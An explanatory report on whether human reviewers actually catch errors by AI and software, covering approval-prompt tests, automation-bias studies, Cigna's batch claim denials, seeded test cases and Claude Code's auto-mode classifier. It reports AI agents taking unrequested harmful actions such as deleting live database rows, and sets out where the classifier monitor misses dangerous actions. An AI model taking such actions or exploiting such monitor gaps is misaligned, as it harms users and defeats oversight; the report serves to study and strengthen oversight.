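Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully users review these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed.

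About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command if it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% if they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The lower figure is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject, so by then many testers may hardly have been reading. But part of the decline could be because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not report whether the command appeared at a random point in the session.

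Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most approvals by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. People may read more carefully when the files are their own.

Usage data suggest that many people still read little of what they approve. Users approve 97% of prompts, which is weak evidence by itself because most of the commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

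Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as including serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This was not an experiment, so the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Teachers and a mark that was too low

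*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and the rest saw one that deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, and asked them all what mark the work deserved.

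A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points off. Teachers' own marks were 1.4 points off on average when a colleague had supposedly given the harsh mark. They were a further 0.3 points off (22% more) when an AI had supposedly given it, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference was 0.2 points. The supposed source made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks.

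The AI label had a smaller effect than the mark itself. Teachers who were told that a colleague had given the mark, and who had the correct answers in front of them, still left on average nearly half of the error in place when the mark was too low and almost two thirds when it was too high. A wrong first verdict can therefore influence a reviewer whether it comes from a person or an AI.

The harsh mark corresponds to a false refusal in an admission system. Rules like those of ETIAS, which let software approve applications but require a person to refuse them, rely on that person to correct such errors. But the experiment involved a single exercise and no real student, and the list made the right mark easier to work out than it usually is. Goulas and colleagues note that the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of real marking could make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

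### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but arranged for its advice to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten.

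The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have scored 90% on the first ten and 0% on the last ten. They were therefore not simply rubber-stamping it, since they overrode some good advice early on and a lot of bad advice later.

But the bad advice still led to errors. Half of the physicians classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their final results overall. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the session, while their final answers did, so the AI's advice was leading them to abandon correct diagnoses. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, though 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

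In the last ten trials, the sound and its picture came from different recordings. The researchers meant this as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it makes the final drop harder to interpret. The AI also failed faster and more completely than a real system probably would. A real fault might affect only one group of patients, which could be even harder for physicians to notice.

### Insurance claims refused in 1.2 seconds

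Many US states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna did this. Its software, PXDX, compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match on Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

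At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the invented archive's 18 minutes per case, they would take 90,000 hours.

The PXDX system saved money by making claims cheaper to refuse. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims had been cheaper. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would never be reviewed again.

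Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described PXDX as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

In May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, and ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were also examining the system. Policyholders sued in California. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, but dismissed the main claim for benefits and half of the original plaintiffs.

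In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not provide another figure. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence. The schedule they proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) allowed motions until May 2027. A second class action was under way in Connecticut.

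The dispute over how many seconds the doctors spent on each claim may matter less than the purpose of their review. Cigna's list of what they reviewed does not mention the patient's medical record. A doctor who sees only the codes can hardly provide the medical judgment a claim might need, and the doctor's signature adds nothing if matching a procedure to a diagnosis is enough to decide the claim.

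### Six causes

Reviewers can approve without checking for several reasons, and an institution needs to know which one applies before it tries to fix the problem.

| Cause | Kind of evidence | A sign of it in an institution's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Experiments and studies of radiologists | Reviewers miss more errors late in a session |
| Rare errors | Mostly indirect | Reviewers miss fewer errors when errors are common |
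| Trust in the system | Experiments, with mixed results | Reviewers catch an error if they cannot see the software's verdict |
| Pressure for speed | Staff accounts and internal documents | Reviewers miss more errors when targets rise |
| Lack of authority | Mostly argument | Reviewers note a problem but approve anyway |
| Missing information | An experiment and individual cases | Reviewers catch an error once they have the full file |

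Fatigue explains only part of Anthropic's results. About 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, and the miss rate rose by another 12 percentage points later on. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the physicians' decline, because their unaided answers did not get worse over the 40 recordings. It may matter more in long sessions of demanding work, such as the mammogram readings during which radiologists' recall declined.

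When errors are rare, careful checking seldom seems useful. If 1% of the archive's high-consequence papers failed the protocol, each of its three reviewers would see one of these failures about every three weeks. Schlicker and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people find it hard to stay vigilant when a system has worked flawlessly. However, none of the three experiments compared rare errors with common ones. The physicians also accepted bad advice even when all the advice they received was wrong, so rarity cannot be the only cause.

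People can still trust a usually correct system's wrong answers after trying to check them. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that a language model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their errors could be harder to find.

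The teacher experiment offers weaker evidence about trust. Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI's perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. Goulas and colleagues also report that the teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with Megalokonomou's explanation.

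A physician who believes that an AI is right 96% of the time, and doubts their own ability to match it, has good reason to defer to it. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, physicians lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. But the hospital loses its safeguard when physicians defer, because it most needs their judgment when the AI is no longer right 96% of the time.

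Employers can also reward speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in a slower process, where doctors reviewed claims that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. Debby Day, one of these doctors, checked guidelines, studies and medical records, and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. In one case, she noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses warned her in late 2020 that Cigna might fire her if she did not work faster. According to Formulary Watch, Cigna responded that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

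Day's account shows how pressure can affect reviewers, but not how many errors it causes. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found heavy mental load worsens automation bias, which gives some indirect support to the idea that rushed reviewers defer more.

Lack of authority has the least evidence of the causes. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument that clinicians can oversee medical AI only if they have time, knowledge of the system, the authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. This is a reasoned opinion, and none of the three experiments varied reviewers' authority. Day's case suggests that formal authority may not be enough. Cigna's doctors had the power to approve or reject expensive treatment, but a doctor who fears dismissal may not use that power freely.

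The evidence on information the AI lacks is stronger. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI did not have, but seeing the AI's predictions did not help them on average.

In one PXDX case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. Reading the record may explain the different result, but so may the fact that the outside doctor did not work for Cigna.

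### Where review worked better

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to act. People who approve almost every command are therefore still willing to disagree with the software. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users know better than the agent what they want. Requests for permission can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. The 39% is evidence that users pay attention to plans, but not that they catch the dangerous ones, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach, and Anthropic does not report how many faulty plans users approved.

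Reviewers can also trust software too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they could count the same evidence twice. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI might have made their diagnoses worse.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that helps to explain such differences. People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done well, and concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

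Reviewers who are more accurate than the software can still be misled by it. On the last 30 recordings, the physicians were more accurate than the AI but did worse with its advice than without it. Most had not noticed that it was failing, so they had no reason to prefer their own judgment. A Claude Code user who reads a plan for the wrong feature does not have this problem, because the user decides which feature to build.

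Review therefore seems to work best when reviewers have relevant knowledge that the software lacks and can tell when to rely on it. It probably also helps if they face few enough decisions to think about each one. These conditions come from comparing studies of very different tasks, and no experiment has tested them together.

At the invented archive, the 80 unclear routine papers meet these conditions better than the 100 high-consequence papers, because each unclear paper comes with a specific question for the reviewer to answer.

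Suppose two of the 100 high-consequence papers fail the protocol each week. Admitting both would cost 10,000, and reviewing all 100 costs 1,000. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the bad papers, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the reviews would prevent an average loss of 1,360 a week. At the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts, they would prevent a loss of only 500, half of what they cost. An 18-minute examination should catch far more than a glance at a prompt, but the archive cannot assume that its reviewers are examining the papers that carefully.

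## Making review a real check and testing it

The invented archive can give reviewers a specific question about each high-consequence paper, as it already does for unclear papers. A reviewer asked only to "check this paper" can do so with a glance. Comparing the dose in the abstract with the doses in the tables and the data file takes longer, but a reviewer who does it will probably notice a mismatch.

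### What reviewers should see

The case file should open with the requirement in doubt, the evidence and the reason for the escalation. For an unclear paper, it might read:

- Requirement: the data behind the paper are available.
- Evidence: the authors' data statement and the web page it links to.
- Reason for escalation: the page asks for a password, so the software could not open the files.

Reviewers need the original documents as well as any summary. Naito points out that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving things out.

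Omissions in the paper itself are also easy to miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Human reviewers may do better, and the archive can help them by listing what each kind of paper should contain, such as the number of patients who dropped out of a trial.

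### What to withhold

The reason for escalation should state a fact without revealing the software's predicted verdict. For example, it could be "The page asks for a password", which the reviewer can investigate, rather than "82% likely to fail", which encourages the reviewer to agree.

In *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, Boos (2026) proposes withholding the AI's assessment from reviewers. Three AI models score each anonymised manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria. By default, a manuscript goes to human reviewers if its average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. The three human reviewers never see the scores, the AI's criticisms or the pass mark. Only the editor, who makes the final decision, sees both assessments.

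No journal has piloted this design. The reviewers would still know that every manuscript they receive has passed the AI screening, which might make them less careful. The editor could also defer to the AI when it disagrees with the reviewers. Boos plans to test the screening on deliberately flawed manuscripts. The same manuscripts could also test the reviewers and the editor.

Withholding the AI's findings has a drawback, because some will be correct and useful. The archive could reveal them after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and send any serious disagreement to a second reviewer. The first reviewer could not change the recorded decision.

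### What reviewers may decide and what to record

When the evidence is insufficient, a form that offers only "approve" and "reject" forces reviewers to guess. They should also be able to ask the applicant for evidence, pass the case to a specialist, or ask the rule's owner what a requirement means.

The reviewer's decision also has to control what happens next. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from a gate, which can stop it. The archive can check which it has by rejecting a test paper and then trying to publish it.

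An entry such as "Alice approved" does not show what Alice saw. A coding agent could alter a file after a reviewer had approved its work, and the log would look the same. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a design that ties each approval to:

- the exact version of the work;
- the evidence shown to the reviewer;
- the version of the rules in force;
- the reviewer's identity and credentials.

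A separate component holds the only credential to carry out the final action, and it blocks the action unless everything matches the record. At the archive, an author who replaced a data file after approval would therefore need a new review.

The archive should also record the reviewer's reason and the time spent reviewing, which would help it meet the legal tests. Even a complete record shows only that a particular person approved a particular version, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the decision may still be wrong.

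### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The physician study found no sign of a benefit from a popular remedy, asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. On the last ten recordings, when all the AI's advice was wrong, physicians who had first recorded their own diagnosis were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance.

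The idea is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they decide. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) still recommends recording a first judgment, partly because it can be analyzed later. In the physician study, the physicians' first answers held steady while the AI got worse, so a hospital that compared them with the AI's answers would have seen disagreement grow. An institution that asks for first judgments should therefore keep them and make this comparison.

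A second reviewer, like a second AI model, helps only if the two make different mistakes. Naito describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer cited court cases that did not exist, and the trial court, also failing to notice, relied on them in an order that an appeal court later overturned. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision and should preferably have different expertise. Reviewing all 100 high-consequence papers a second time would bring the archive's weekly total to 280, well above its capacity of 200, so it could do this for only a few.

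Some indirect evidence supports giving reviewers protected time, which managers cannot fill with other work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. People followed wrong advice in only about 7% of cases, which may have been too few to show a change in frequency.

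Requiring written reasons and rotating reviewers are plausible remedies, but neither has direct evidence in this setting. Having to name the table that supports a decision could make a reviewer open it, but a busy reviewer can also paste the same sentence into every file. Rotation should help if fatigue is causing poor reviews, but it will not help a reviewer who lacks the data file. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between work with and without AI, which might also preserve their skills. They argue for a set of measures but do not test them.

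### Why an approval rate proves little

An institution can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is catching bad cases. If 30 of 1,000 cases are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 cases at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. To distinguish between them, the institution needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

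Checking a random sample of past reviews usually doesn't work well as a test because bad cases are too rare. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed unannounced among a reviewer's real cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a way to build such cases for testing scientific judgment. Applied to the archive, it would work like this:

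1. A specialist thoroughly checks a real drug trial and confirms that it satisfies the protocol.
2. The archive keeps the verified original.
3. Someone makes one known change, such as altering a dose in the abstract from 5 to 50 milligrams.
4. The archive records where the error is and how a reviewer could find it.

The method also compares an ordinary request for review with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If reviewers catch the altered dose only after the explicit instruction, they can find it but are not checking closely enough. If they miss it both times, they may need training or a different case file.

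### What 30 out of 40 means

Suppose the archive seeds four cases a week for ten weeks, and its reviewers catch 30 of the 40. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60–86%. If two real high-consequence papers a week fail the protocol and reviewers catch them at the same rate, review prevents an average loss of 7,500 a week and costs 1,000. At 60%, the bottom of the interval, it would prevent 6,000. The four extra cases raise the weekly total from 180 to 184 and, in the simple queueing model, lengthen the mean time to a decision from an hour to an hour and a quarter.

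A reviewer could catch every seeded case by rejecting everything, so the test also needs clean cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends scoring false alarms as well as misses. It uses a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of bad cases rejected) − z(share of good cases rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution. A value of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell good cases from bad ones.

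In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. A hypothetical reviewer who caught 75% of the errors but objected to 40% of the correct ratings would score only 0.93, despite catching more errors.

The better reviewer for an institution depends on what each error costs. If two of the archive's 100 high-consequence papers are bad, the experts' error rates would cost an average of 6,580 a week and the imaginary reviewer's would cost 6,420. The totals are close because the imaginary reviewer's extra refusals cancel out most of the benefit of catching more bad papers.

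A difference in d′ this small could easily be due to chance. In the example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the standard error is still about 0.25 with 100 bad and 100 clean cases.

Some test cases should enter the system at the start, because a bad case may never reach a reviewer. Suppose software refuses 40 of 100 bad routine papers, escalates 40 and admits 20. If reviewers catch 75% of those they see, they stop 30, and the whole system stops 70. Better reviewers would not stop the 20 that the software admitted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring this end-to-end rate for AI companies, where AI monitors already do most of the monitoring of AI agents. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

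### Making seeded cases realistic

Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that decides whether to withhold an AI's answers to questions about a database. Checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors, though some of those answers would have been withheld even without the planted error. The software withheld only 43.7% of the answers the AI itself had got wrong.

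The size of an error also affects whether reviewers catch it. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. An archive that planted only tenfold changes in dose would therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch smaller changes.

Errors can also become harder for people to catch as the software improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking matches made by face-recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the faces in the remaining ones looked more alike to people, and at the strictest setting reviewers caught false matches less than half as often as at lower settings. The archive should therefore run each seeded paper through its automated checks and use mainly those that pass. It should also replace old cases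 with copies of errors that audits and appeals have recently found.

Seeding may make reviewers more alert, because it makes bad papers more common. Adding four seeded bad papers to 100 that include two real ones raises the share of bad papers from 2% to almost 6%. This could help while the seeding continues, but the measured detection rate might not hold if the archive stopped seeding.

### Fairness to staff and safety for everyone else

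Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist and how the archive will use the results, but not which cases are seeded. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers who fear punishment for missing a seeded case might reject good papers or spend their time trying to spot the seeded ones.

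Each person also reviews too few cases to support a ranking. If each of the archive's three reviewers gets about 13 of the 40 cases, one who catches 10 has a detection rate of 77%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 92%. The archive should use the combined results to improve the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers should see the answer soon afterwards and be able to challenge it, since whoever built the case may have made a mistake.

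A seeded paper must never go online, even if a reviewer approves it. The archive can keep a list, hidden from reviewers, of all seeded papers and have its publishing software block them. Staff should test the block before sending reviewers the first seeded paper. When the test case is a dangerous command from an AI agent, the command should run only in an isolated copy of the system, if at all. The archive also needs permission to alter an author's paper, and should put an invented name on the altered version so that nobody attributes the error to the author.

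### Auditing the cases that reviewers never see

At the archive, software decides about 820 of the 1,000 weekly submissions without a reviewer. A random audit of these decisions can find kinds of error that the automated checks aren't designed to detect. The auditor should examine each case without knowing what the software decided.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food-assistance programme, and its results illustrate the value of also reviewing cases that software does not flag. Even when the AI found every error it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27. But flagged cases got no further review in the simulation, so failed corrections stayed in place. An audit should therefore include some cases that a reviewer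 has already decided.

If the archive audits six automatic decisions a week, it will check about 300 a year. If it finds no errors in a year, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3 ÷ n rule. Together with the four seeded cases, the audits bring the weekly total to 190 and the mean time to a decision to two hours. The archive should sample refusals separately from admissions, because a sample of all decisions might include hardly any refusals.

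Appeals provide some evidence about refusals with little extra work. Suppose the archive refuses 100 papers, 10 authors appeal, and 6 of them win. If the appeal decisions are right, between 6 and 96 of the refusals were wrong, because any number of the 90 authors who did not appeal could have had a good case. The 60% reversal rate among appeals therefore can't be applied to all 100 refusals. Auditing a random sample of the 90 refusals that were not appealed would narrow the range.

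A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, because the original decisions may be good or the people who hear appeals may be deferring to them. An appeal should therefore go to someone who has not seen the first reviewer's reasoning. Authors will not appeal when their papers are wrongly admitted, so the archive should give readers an easy way to report those papers.

### Turning results into better checks

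The archive should make a named person responsible for acting on the results, with the authority to change the protocol and the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people follow results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight is needed because a reviewer with one paper open cannot see that the same mistake has occurred 30 times this month.

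The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues logs the differences between what the software proposed and what the reviewer approved, so that a recurring correction can become an automated check. For example, if reviewers often find that the number of patients in a paper differs from the number in its data file, software can compare the two. The authors could then fix the mismatch before a reviewer spends time on it.

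Adding a check is safer than skipping review because of past agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested two rules for skipping review on records of past human decisions. One rule skipped review of code changes that affected only documentation. This rule, combined with reusing earlier decisions on identical cases, raised the share of skipped reviews from 0.9% to 8.5%, and the outcomes differed from the reviewers' decisions in only about 1% of the skipped cases.

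The other rule, which skipped review of short machine translations from low-risk sources if they passed checks on terminology and structure, performed badly. In about 63% of the additional passages it skipped, the outcome differed from the human translator's decision. Many of the translators' edits smoothed clumsy wording or moved phrases, changes the checks did not cover. An edit does not prove that the original was wrong, and the rule never ran in a live system. But an institution can use the same method to test a rule on old cases before letting new ones skip review.

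### Loosening review in stages

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that Utah had allowed the company Nolla Health to let AI prescribe acne treatments. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the company's plan:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
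2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Meeting these targets would be weaker evidence than it may seem. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to 3%. Physicians in the first stage also review prescriptions the AI has already written, so they may sometimes agree out of deference. Adding a few prescriptions with known errors would help to show how often this happens.

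The last stage serves a different purpose from the first. Its 10% sample can measure the error rate, but it includes only about one in ten bad prescriptions, so reviewers will not catch most errors before they do harm. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for the archive's drug trials.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has larger early stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months. The company also grades each disagreement between its AI and a clinician by medical risk. This is more informative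 than an agreement rate, which counts a dangerous dose and a harmless difference of opinion equally.

The archive could loosen review in the same way for one type of routine paper at a time. Jarmak recommends widening an AI agent's authority in steps within a single class of action, without counting evidence from other classes. Good results on surveys would therefore not justify less review of computer-checked proofs. The archive should also decide in advance what would make it return to an earlier stage, such as a new version of the software or an audit that finds more errors than the target allows. High-consequence papers should stay at the first stage.

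### Warning signs

Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so the archive should confirm the cause before it changes anything.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more seeded cases late in a session | Fatigue | Shorten sessions and add breaks |
| Reviews get faster and reviewers miss more seeded cases | Pressure for speed | Remove quotas and protect review time |
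| Reviewers note a problem but approve the case | Lack of authority or fear of the consequences | Let them hold or refuse cases, and protect those who do |
| Reviewers catch an error only when they get the full file | The case file leaves out evidence | Add the original documents |
| Reviewers' first judgments differ from the software's more and more often | The software is failing, or the cases have changed | Send more cases to people and retest the software |
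| Reviewers catch nearly all seeded cases, but audits find errors they missed | The seeded cases are too easy | Build new ones from recent real errors |
| Reviewers catch more bad cases but also refuse more good ones | Fear of missing a seeded case | Score both errors and stop judging individuals by the results |
| Reviewers make the same correction every week | A missing check or a vague requirement | Add the check or rewrite the requirement |
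| Almost no appeals succeed | Good decisions, or deference to the first reviewer | Have someone decide a sample of refusals again without seeing the first decision |
| Audits find more errors among automatic decisions | Overconfident software or a new kind of case | Widen the review band and reset the thresholds |

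## Whether a second automated check should replace the reviewer

If tests show that reviewers miss many bad cases, an institution may do better to send some of their cases to another AI model instead. A model does not tire over a long session, and each check costs little. It can also settle the easier doubtful cases, leaving reviewers with fewer and harder ones. The method in *Trust or Escalate* similarly passes some cases from a cheaper model to a stronger one.

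*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once AI agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility, and allows AI to help with the oversight.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, where a second model approves or blocks actions that a user would otherwise have to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes for an action:

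1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check.
2. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the second model toward a bad decision, and it keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages. However, the second model may lack a relevant fact. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the second model's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

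Under more than twenty default rules, the model must block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code, or affect other people's work. It must also judge whether the user authorised the particular action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the model should block an attempt to delete the shared ones.

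The model first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. In the March tests, this second check removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

| Test set | Error measured | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
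| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

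When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually means that the agent has to try again, which takes none of the user's time.

By August, Anthropic had given the model more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On a commissioned set of artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but the model also caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed. In the test with 1,053 testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The test sets differ, so these figures do not show a steady improvement on March's 17%.

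The August figures include no new false-alarm rate. One customer, Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. Many of those blocks could have been mistakes, because at March's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some fixed rules remain. For example, by default no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

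### The comparison of flagged sessions

Auto mode also did better in the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

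Users chose auto mode themselves at the time, so the comparison was not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in skill as well as in the riskiness of their work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm, so if it missed the same dangers as the automated check, auto mode would look safer than it was.

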